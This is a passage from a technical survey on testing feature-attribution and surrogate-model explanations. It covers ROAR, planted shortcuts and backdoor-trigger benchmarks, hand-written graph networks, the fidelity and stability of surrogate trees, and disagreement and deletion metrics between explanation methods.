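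Fine-tuning, a gentler change to the parameters than randomization, raises the same difficulty. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared maps of chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning, using LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. It scored the overlap between the highlighted areas from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Inception v3 seemed more stable than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM (0.78 against 0.70), but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.64 against 0.69). The amount of change in a map is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has changed.

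### Removing pixels and retraining

Passing a randomization test doesn't show that a map highlights the right pixels. A natural next step is to delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the model's accuracy falls. But it may fall only because a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything the model saw in training.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this with a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

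1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest scores by the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. Hooker and colleagues ran this test with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, on ImageNet, photographs of food and photographs of birds. They trained five networks for each combination. As controls, they removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector.

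In the random control on ImageNet, removing a random 90% of the pixels cut the network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained network still reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from giving the network images unlike those it was trained on.

Retraining also exposes bad rankings that a simple deletion test would miss. Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and removed the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't drop until they began removing the informative features.

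Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, on every dataset and at every level of removal. A new network could classify the images more accurately after the pixels these methods ranked highest were removed than after random pixels were removed. The three methods performed similarly. With 90% of the pixels removed, the gap between the best and worst was 3.62 percentage points on ImageNet, 4.22 on birds and 5.17 on food. SmoothGrad did no better than random removal, and when applied to plain or integrated gradients it did worse than a single map.

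Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Part of the improvement may come from the treatment of signs, since squaring moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Squaring a single map lifted the three basic methods slightly above random. The rest of the improvement must come from combining squaring with averaging.

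#### What a retrained network can show

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the original. Suppose each training image has its label stamped in two corners, and the original network reads only the left stamp. An accurate attribution would highlight the left stamp. If that stamp were removed, a new network would learn to read the right one and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would rate the accurate attribution as useless.

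Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network, and that testing several levels of removal can reveal when all copies of a redundant feature are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. That seems right, so a poor score doesn't establish that an attribution is inaccurate for the network it came from.

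ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, did much better. It also slightly beat the paper's own method, but blurring that method's maps brought the two about level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

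Redundancy between neighbouring pixels is a likely explanation. If a method removes scattered pixels, a new network can infer them from the pixels next to them. A smooth map removes whole regions, leaving no nearby pixels to infer them from. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image.

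The shape of the holes can also reveal the correct label, as can the patterns of selected words that Jacovi and Goldberg examined. If a method removes the outline of a dog, it leaves a dog-shaped gap that a new network can learn to recognize.

### Planting a shortcut

To test an attribution directly, a researcher needs to know what the model relies on. One way to know this is to add a shortcut to the training data, such as a mark that always accompanies one label, and check that the trained model uses it. A good attribution should then highlight the mark.

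In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) altered texts by inserting special tokens that determined the label, trained BERT and recurrent classifiers on these texts, and checked whether each attribution method ranked the inserted tokens at the top. Some of the most popular configurations of these methods did badly even on the simplest shortcuts. The results varied with the model, the dataset, the kind of shortcut, and details that users rarely report, such as how a method turns a token's vector of gradients into one score.

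In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used a backdoor, a kind of shortcut that attackers plant to control a classifier. They added a faint watermark, called the trigger, to some training images and gave those images a false label. The trained network classified ordinary images normally but gave the false label when the trigger was present, with a success rate of up to 100%.

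An attribution for the false label should highlight the trigger. The benchmark takes the highest-scoring pixels and replaces them with the same pixels from the clean image. It then measures two things:

- **Trigger recall** is the share of the trigger's pixels that the attribution selected. If the test selects 5% of the image, a random ranking would find about 5% of the trigger.
- **Attack success rate** is how often the repaired image still gets the false label, so a lower rate is better.

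The replacement pixels come from the real photograph, so the repaired image contains no grey holes. The network also stays the same throughout, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on three image datasets. Pixel-level methods generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method, whose maps are too coarse to show a fine pattern. Plain gradients and their close relatives did best on CIFAR-10, while integrated gradients and its variants did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the trigger.

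Gradients did much better in this test than in ROAR, but the two tests treated signs differently. Yang and colleagues found that plain gradients consistently did better without their signs, so they used absolute values in the main comparison.

A trigger is an imperfect ground truth, however, because the network might need only part of a watermark to recognize it. An attribution that accurately highlighted that part would score lower for missing the rest. This might help explain why, surprisingly, the attributions didn't locate more visible triggers any better. Yang and colleagues suggest a related reason, that a network can learn an obvious trigger without finely tuning its weights to it.

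### Writing the model by hand

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed this uncertainty by choosing every parameter of 14 graph neural networks themselves. These networks represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and each atom combines information from its neighbours. Each network detects one chemical pattern, such as a carbon atom with one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules.

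The correct attribution gives every atom in the pattern a higher score than every atom outside it. Matuszek and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the pattern scores higher than one from outside it, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an attribution of all zeros scores 0.5.

They tried two final steps for each network. One takes the largest response from any atom. The other combines the responses in a way that never exceeds 1. Both detect the patterns perfectly, but the attribution scores differ greatly:

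| Method | Mean AUROC, largest response | Mean AUROC, capped output |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |

A model with two inputs reproduces the main failures:

y = min(1, x₁·(1 + x₂))

Let x₁ be an atom in the pattern and x₂ a neighbour outside it, where 1 means present and 0 absent. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is present, whether or not x₂ is. With both present, the product is 2, well above the cap. A small change to either input does not change the output, so saliency and gradient × input assign both atoms a score of zero. This saturation problem explains the scores of 0.500.

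Integrated gradients starts from an empty molecule and increases both inputs together. The product reaches the cap when each input is about 0.62. Up to that point, x₂ raises the output, so it receives an attribution of 0.19, and x₁ receives 0.81. The attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, but x₂ gets credit for an effect it has only when the atoms are partly present, which never happens in a real molecule.

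Matuszek and colleagues traced mistakes in their own networks to the same cause. In one molecule, integrated gradients scored a carbon atom outside the pattern higher than a nitrogen group within it. For another pattern, the method's ranking was imperfect in about 15% of molecules.

They then wrote a second network for the carbon-and-oxygen pattern to make this problem worse, adding layers that pass information along without changing the decision on real molecules. With the original network, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule. With the new one, the mean AUROC was still 0.97, but the ranking was perfect in only 7.6% of molecules. The attributions can differ because the two networks agree on whole atoms but not on the partly present atoms along the integration path.

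The scores in the first column have a different cause. If a molecule contains the pattern twice, the network passes on only the largest response, so the gradient goes back to only one copy. The ground truth counts both copies, which lowers saliency's score. That ground truth is debatable, since removing either copy alone would leave the network's output unchanged.

### From planted features to learned ones

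Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank methods. Hand-written networks can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how often it happens in trained networks. The table supports their caution, because changing only the last step moved saliency's score from 0.972 to 0.500. Saliency therefore has no single score that could carry over to another model.

The causes of failure generalize more easily than the scores. Saturation can also occur in trained networks, and any model can behave differently on the intermediate inputs that integrated gradients uses. One test for saturation in a trained network is to remove a feature and check whether the output changes much more than the feature's gradient predicts.

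Good results on planted-feature tests are harder to generalize. A planted mark usually occupies a small area and determines the answer by itself, while other features that a network learns may be spread across the input, overlap, or matter only in combination. A method that finds a watermark might still fail on a texture or on an interaction between two words.

The researcher also knows where the planted mark is, unlike a user looking for an unknown fault. In *Post hoc Explanations May be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on artificial signals and tested whether explanations would reveal the problem to someone who didn't know what the signal was. The methods, which included gradient attributions, were ineffective, especially for signals that don't stand out as an object, such as a blurred background.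 Attributions also wrongly suggested that some normal models relied on the signal.

Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the shortcut test for each new combination of task and model, which brings the test closer to the conditions in which people will use the attribution. Adding a model trained without the shortcut would also allow false alarms to be measured.

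## Measurements of how well surrogate trees match their models

In published tests, small surrogate trees have matched their models on roughly 75% to 98% of held-out inputs. This match rate depends on the data as well as the tree, and two trees with the same rate can contain quite different questions.

### Fidelity and tree size

Recent results for boosted ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small trees, are similar to those Craven reported for telephone faults in the 1990s. State and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular program for building these ensembles, to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A surrogate tree with three levels of questions matched the ensemble on 92.1% of held-out cases. A fourth level raised this to 94.0% and a fifth to 94.8%.

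The deeper trees also produced more complicated explanations. The three-level tree gave an average of 4.3 rules describing what would have to change for a person to get the opposite prediction, compared with 14.4 for the five-level tree.

On four credit datasets, three-level trees scored between 76.7% and 98.3%. The highest score may be due more to the data than to the tree, because few borrowers in that dataset default and a tree that always predicted repayment would probably score well too.

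A tree can also match its model well overall but provide weak support for individual explanations. State and colleagues looked for rules from leaves where the tree matches the ensemble at least 95% of the time. With the three-level census tree, they found such a rule for only 70% of the people they tested.

They also compared two rules for one person with a high predicted income. A tree trained directly on the census data gave the rule "capital gains above 7,055.5 and age above 20". The surrogate for XGBoost gave "capital gains above 7,073.5 and education level at most 12.5". State and colleagues take this to mean that the first model relies on age and XGBoost on education. But the second rule comes from the surrogate, so it doesn't establish what XGBoost relies on. The education condition also doesn't necessarily mean that less education favoured a high income, because the rule lists every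 answer on the path to a leaf, including any that made little difference to the prediction.

A tree can be smaller if each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a single number. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) tested such trees on simulated data in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*. In one test, the effect of one feature grew steadily with the value of another. Trees with an average of 2.3 leaves reproduced an XGBoost model's predictions with an R² of 0.963. Reaching 0.991 took an average of 14.3 leaves because a tree needs many steps to approximate a smooth change, as it does with a diagonal boundary. In another test, the effects changed abruptly between four groups. Two of the four tree algorithms produced exactly four leaves in all 100 repeats, while the other two split on a less useful feature and needed more leaves.

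### Trees around a single input

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares local surrogates for a network with four hidden layers. Its neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree. Training then softens the splits and adjusts them all together, much as in Frosst and Hinton's soft trees. The table gives the average R² on three of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Linear formula | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
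|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On the diabetes data, the neural decision tree matched the model far better than the ordinary tree did, but a linear formula did nearly as well and is much easier to read. On the Ames data, the linear formula beat both trees. A tree's low fidelity may therefore mean only that the model is close to linear in that region. Softening the splits improves fidelity, but several leaves then contribute to each prediction, so no single path fully explains it.

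The paper also reports that, as the network gained hidden layers, the fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell after two or three layers, and that of linear formulas often dropped below 0.2. Depth alone can't explain these drops, because the network in the table has four hidden layers and a linear formula still reached 0.886 on the diabetes data.

### How often the questions change

If regenerating a surrogate tree changes its splits, it is hard to treat any one version as the explanation. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how often this happens by keeping a random forest fixed and growing 100 surrogate trees from different random sets of queries, each nine times the size of the training data. They counted two trees as different if any split used a different feature or cutoff. Across eight datasets, the 100 trees had between 70 and 100 different structures,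 and on five of the datasets no two trees were the same.

The instability comes from choosing one question at a time. If two questions score almost equally well, a new sample can reverse their order, and every question below that point may then change. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept adding queries at each node until the best question would probably win again on a new sample. For two competing questions, their test requires about this many queries:

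n ≈ 2·(z·σ/Δ)²

Here Δ is the difference between the questions' Gini scores, σ is the sampling variation in that difference per query, and z is 1.28 if we accept a 10% risk of a different choice. If σ is 0.2, a difference of 0.01 requires about 1,300 queries, but a difference of 0.001 requires about 131,000.

With up to 500,000 queries per node, the number of different structures in 100 attempts fell to between 4 and 41, and the most common one appeared 13 to 86 times. One of the most stable trees came from a forest that diagnosed depression from an 88-item questionnaire. It appeared in 86 of the 100 attempts and uses at most five of the items for any patient.

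The extra queries made the trees more stable but didn't improve their fidelity. Trees grown to imitate the forest agreed with it about 80% of the time, whether or not they were stable. Ordinary trees trained on the real data, without using the forest's predictions, agreed with it about as often. Agreement at this level may show little more than that both models learned from the same data.

*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) tests smaller trees, with three levels of questions, and ignores differences in cutoffs when comparing them. With 1,000 queries, the most common structure appeared in 44 of 100 attempts on mammography data and in 11 of 100 on measurements of breast cancer cells. Even the first question varied. At least 64 of the mammography trees started with whether the tumour had an irregular shape, and at least 27 started with whether it had a well-defined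 edge. With up to 100,000 queries, the most common structure appeared in all 100 attempts on the mammography data and in 94 on the cell data. With seven levels of questions, however, the method no longer made the cell-data trees more stable, because too many different trees did about equally well.

Some of this instability is harmless, because the competing breast cancer trees mostly used the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which are closely related measurements. Extra queries can identify which of two trees is slightly closer to the model, but the other tree describes it almost as well. Both studies kept the forest fixed, so retraining it on new patients could change the surrogate again.

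Stability scores also depend on what researchers compare. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports a score of 0.986 out of 1 for ordinary local trees on breast cancer data, but it compares the trees' feature importance scores, which can stay similar even when the trees' splits change.

### Uneven fidelity between groups

A tree can match a model well on average but poorly for one group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested small trees and other surrogates on four datasets. The largest gap for a tree occurred with a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam: fidelity for the racial group that the tree matched worst was 11.5 percentage points below the average. On the other three datasets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the gap was at most 1.5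 points.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. For one model that predicts deaths in intensive care, the tree's rate of agreement with the model differed by only 1.2 points between men and women, but its AUROC differed by 8.1 points. AUROC here measures how well the tree ranks the patients the model predicts will die above the others. The two gaps probably differ so much because the model predicts few deaths.

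Uneven fidelity can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model approves loans for two groups, A and B, and call the difference between their approval rates the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that:

tree's gap − model's gap = (mean error for A) − (mean error for B)

The mean error is the average of the tree's output minus the model's. If the model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, while the tree approves 50% of both, the mean error is 0 for group A and 0.10 for group B. The tree shows no gap between the groups, although the model's approval rates differ by 10 percentage points. If the groups are the same size, this tree could still have an overall fidelity of 95%.

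Balagopalan and colleagues tried to even out the trees' fidelity by repeating examples from smaller groups until every group was equally common in the training data. This made little difference on most datasets. Training a fairer neural network on the law school data reduced the average difference in agreement between racial groups from 7.4 points to 0.8, but increased the difference in AUROC from 5.8 points to 7.0.

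### Why high fidelity is not enough

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches its model, which may itself be wrong about the world. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares fidelity with real-world accuracy for linear surrogates. A neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, while a linear formula trained on the real costs scored 0.78. A second linear formula, trained to imitate the network, matched its predictions with an R² of 0.92 but scored only 0.67 on the real costs.

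Eshbaugh's explanation is that the surrogate missed the behaviour that made the network more accurate than a simple model. This can't be the only reason, because the formula trained on real costs is also linear and did better. The surrogate probably copied some of the network's errors as well.

Eshbaugh did not test trees, but they could have the same problem. If a tree reproduces 92% of the variation in a network's output, the missing 8% could include whatever makes the network better than a simpler model. That omission would matter more to someone who wants to know why the network is accurate or what drives insurance costs than to someone who only wants a summary of the network's outputs.

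In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes. The network's typical error was 0.519 for these incomes and 0.927 for the top 10%, where the surrogate predicted real prices better than the network did. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 for both groups, so it did not reflect the network's lower reliability for the top 10%.

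High fidelity also doesn't establish that a surrogate reaches its answers in the same way as the model. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, therefore add an intervention to their definition of a faithful surrogate. They studied pretrained networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. A simple rule counts as faithful to such a network if it meets four conditions:

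- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
- Its labels agree with the network's at a score of at least 0.8, after correction for chance.
- It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

For the network TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention they receive in one late layer. When Biloš and colleagues made those attention weights equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class. This shows that the network depends on the attention pattern, although later steps may also contribute. The rule met all four conditions on 40 of 49 datasets. For a second network, TabICLv2, the rule chooses the class whose average vector is closest to the new row's, and it met the conditions on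 43. For a third network, Mitra, the best rule was 4.5 points less accurate than the network, so it failed the test.

All of these surrogates use the network's internal values, and none of them is a tree. The intervention test can't be used on a tree grown from queries, because the tree's splits don't refer to any part of the network that a researcher could preserve or change.

### What queries alone can uncover

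Finding faults in a model's behaviour depends less on access to its internals. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw: an underestimated risk for some group of patients, a reversed risk factor, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It received only the predictions for inputs it chose, and it wasn't told which models had flaws.

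GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures involved the same audited model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra had no script, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw and the planted flaws were large, so it may not do as well on subtle or unexpected ones.

Of the 1,089 problems from the audits that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real that was too small or too local to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

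GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, with an average R² of 0.976. These surrogates were long sums, with a median of 128 terms, rather than trees. An analyst's 42-term formula scored 0.959. The audit therefore shows that queries can reveal large flaws in a model's behaviour, but it does not show that a small tree would display them.

As in Eshbaugh's experiments, an accurate description of a model was a poor description of the real world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws. Only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

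### Rudin's objection

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people should not rely on such proxies when the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. An imperfect explanation is wrong for some people, and nobody can identify them from the explanation alone. Rudin recommends using a model that people can understand instead. Balagopalan and colleagues add that the errors may affect some groups more than others.

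How much accuracy an understandable model loses depends on the task. In Liu and Yang's stroke data, logistic regression, the more transparent model, scored 0.794 for both outcomes on a measure equivalent to AUROC, and the neural networks scored 0.791 and 0.789. On the census data, however, XGBoost was right 85.1% of the time and a three-level tree 80.2%. A larger but still readable model might close some of that gap.

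One reply to Rudin is that regulators and outside researchers often can't choose the model. They may have only query access to a commercial system, and a surrogate can suggest faults for them to check on the system itself. Bastani and colleagues, for example, confirmed that the pattern in their diabetes tree was also in the original forest. State and colleagues' program similarly tests its suggested changes on the original model to estimate how often they would reverse the prediction. An imperfect tree used this way may lead to missed faults and false alarms, but further queries can catch the false alarms.

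This reply is less helpful to someone who wants to know why a model rejected their loan application. Querying the model further can confirm that it rejects similar applicants, but not that it reached its decision through the questions in the tree.

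## What happens when different extractors explain the same prediction

Extractors can return very different evidence about one prediction without any of it being wrong. In the three-word model, the prediction to explain is 0.5 for the input 111. For each of four methods, the table shows the evidence and a question it answers correctly.

| Method | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
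| Attention weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | What share of the weighted average does each word's value receive? |
| Input gradient | −0.54 | 1.09 | −0.10 | How fast does the output change as the word gets slightly stronger? |
| Leave-one-out | −0.5 | 0.625 | −0.1 | How much does the word add, given the other two? |
| One-question tree | not used | "Is it present?" | not used | Which single question separates outputs above 0 from the rest? |

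Word 1 takes the largest share of attention, which halves the output but never moves it across 0. The extractors' answers conflict only if we read all of them as measures of importance. Word 1 would then be at once the main reason for the favourable output, the main thing counting against it, and irrelevant.

### How often explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared, so they compared the top features, their order and the signs of their scores.

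Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. The last column below uses them to compare the attention weights with the gradient for 111. Measures that need a cutoff use the top two words, and attention weights count as positive.

| Measure | What it counts | Attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both explanations | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position in both | 0 |
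| Sign agreement | Top features in both with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |

The same two explanations can agree perfectly on one measure and not at all on another. The gradient and leave-one-out agree perfectly on all six measures, even though their scores for word 2 are 1.09 and 0.625.

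Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from queries. On records of criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. This is probably because gradient × input and integrated gradients multiply by the input and so estimate each feature's contribution, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the prediction is to each feature.

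Agreement figures also need a comparison with chance. The defendants' records had only seven features, so any two sets of five must share at least three, which makes the minimum feature agreement 0.6. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. That is very low, but two random rankings of a typical text would score only about 0.02.

Agreement between extractors also depends on the units they score. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP both scored large patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

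In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues asked whether agreement between extractors is worth aiming for. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants on five text tasks. The average Kendall's τ was 0.27 among the attribution methods and 0.17 between them and attention. Agreement depended heavily on the model. On short film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.87 for a recurrent network but only 0.05 for DistilBERT, a small transformer.

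Jain and Wallace treated attention's weak correlation with gradients as evidence against attention. By that standard, nearly every method would fail on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues reject the standard because a ranking describes only a narrow part of what a model does, and several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, there may be no correct way to rank one above the other.

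Two methods can share a flaw, so high agreement between them does not prove quality either. Agreement also does not protect against deception, because people can build models and surrogates to produce misleading explanations.

Neely and colleagues recommend testing each method directly, as Atanasova and colleagues did in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). That study defined several desirable properties, including faithfulness and agreement with words that people had marked, and measured each one separately. It covered three tasks and three kinds of model, according to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), which includes the study.

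### Which disagreements are informative

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) suggests some checks to make before concluding that two methods really disagree. The two methods should explain the same output, score the same units, and use the same baseline and the same rule for filling in missing features. Each result should also be close to what its method would give with more computation.

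In the three-word model, the Shapley values for input 111 with an empty input as the baseline are (−0.23, 0.93, −0.20), almost the same as the (−0.22, 0.93, −0.20) from integrated gradients. If the baseline is instead the average over all eight inputs, the Shapley value of word 2 drops from 0.93 to 0.39. Comparing that value with integrated gradients would show a large disagreement caused entirely by the baseline.

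*GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to how methods divide up joint effects. In one example, word 1 does nothing by itself but halves the output when word 2 is present. Leave-one-out assigns the whole loss to word 1, for a score of −0.5, while the Shapley value averages word 1's effect over the orders in which the words can be added, for a score of −0.23.

Some developers treat disagreement between extractors as a warning about the prediction. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study, compares Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps of blood smears. The highlighted areas overlapped by an average of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system would send a case with an overlap of 0.29 to a person for review. The warning is useful only if the maps disagree more often when the model is wrong. They could also disagree about a correct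 prediction because the methods measure different things.

### Scoring explanations by deleting words

A direct test changes the input and checks whether the model responds as the explanation implies. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, give formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let p(x) be the model's probability for its predicted class, and let r be the words that the explanation selects:

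comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

An explanation rates better when its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low. To score a full ranking of tokens, DeYoung and colleagues selected the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaged the results.

Gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five of them, so the better extractor usually depended on which score was used. Many of the gaps were small. For film reviews, comprehensiveness (higher is better) was 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, and sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.112 for gradients and 0.097 for attention.

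LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six datasets. But LIME fits its scores to the model's predictions on altered copies of the text, so a deletion test like comprehensiveness measures something close to what LIME was fitted to predict.

Deleting words, like deleting pixels, gives the model unfamiliar inputs. A sufficiency test that keeps a fifth of a review leaves a string of disconnected words. If a classifier labels any very short fragment negative, every explanation of a positive review will look insufficient and every explanation of a negative review excellent.

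Running the model on only the words each extractor selects can favor the extractor whose selections look more familiar to the model. One extractor may select a phrase that still reads naturally, while another selects scattered words that the model did rely on. The phrase may score better only because it is more like the text the model was trained on. Retraining on the altered inputs, as ROAR does for images, makes them familiar, but it tests a new model instead of the one that made the prediction.

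### Attention against gradients in language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random selections of the same size, which suffer from deletion too. Their test keeps the top 20% of tokens and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (p(r alone) − p(empty)) / (p(x) − p(empty))

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty text, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The test repeats this for 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance should score about 50%.

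Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with up to eight billion parameters, averaging attention over all layers and heads. With deletion, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and English-language task. Gradients scored below 50% in half of the combinations, while attention did so in four. In some film reviews, the gradient ranking put "a" above words such as "gorgeous".

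Retention is a kind of sufficiency score, and attention usually did better on sufficiency in the ERASER comparison too, so these results need not contradict the earlier advantage of gradients in comprehensiveness. Attention may be better at finding a few words that are enough for the answer, and gradients at finding words whose removal damages it.

The winner also changed with the model and the language. On French film reviews, gradients beat attention by 73.4% to 59.6% for LFM2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. On German texts, attention beat gradients by 82.7% to 80.4% for Qwen 2.5. These figures don't isolate the effect of language, because the models and the kinds of text differ too. GPT-2's win rate was 37.6% on English reviews that Basu and Chakraborty translated into French, compared with 15.8% on the original French reviews.

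The French result also depends on how many tokens are kept. In a separate test of LFM2, gradients did only slightly better than attention with the top 20% of tokens (66.9% to 64.0%), but attention did better with the top 10% (76.6% to 60.2%).

#### Replacing words instead of deleting them

As an alternative to deletion, Basu and Chakraborty filled the gaps with tokens from other texts, which keeps the length the same. The result is still not natural language, but it is strange in a different way. The largest change came when Llama 3.2 had to judge whether one sentence followed from another:

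| How the other tokens were removed | Attention | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Replaced | 42.6% | 83.4% |

Attention performs best by a narrow margin with deletion, but it does worse than random selection with replacement, where gradients perform best by a wide margin, even though the model, texts and rankings are the same. Most changes were much smaller. Switching between deletion and replacement moved attention across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence in only five of the 28 combinations. They recommend reporting both results and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

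The wording of the prompt can also reverse the result. For GPT-2 on short film-review sentences, attention did better than gradients with the standard prompt (72.7% to 62.0%), but gradients did better with a shorter one (55.2% to 43.4%). However, GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of the sentences correctly with these prompts, respectively, and guessing would score 50%. These results may not apply to a model that does the task well.

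### Keeping the same amount of text

Another kind of test removes tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. If a token's score is 0.9, the test keeps its vector 90% of the time and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favors methods with high average scores, because the test keeps more of the text for them.

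On film reviews, random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and DeepLIFT's scores got 0.087, in a version of the measure where higher is better. The random scores did better because they kept an average of 80 words, compared with 20 for DeepLIFT.

Huang and Chan's solution is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m)·Σ_i s_i^α = π

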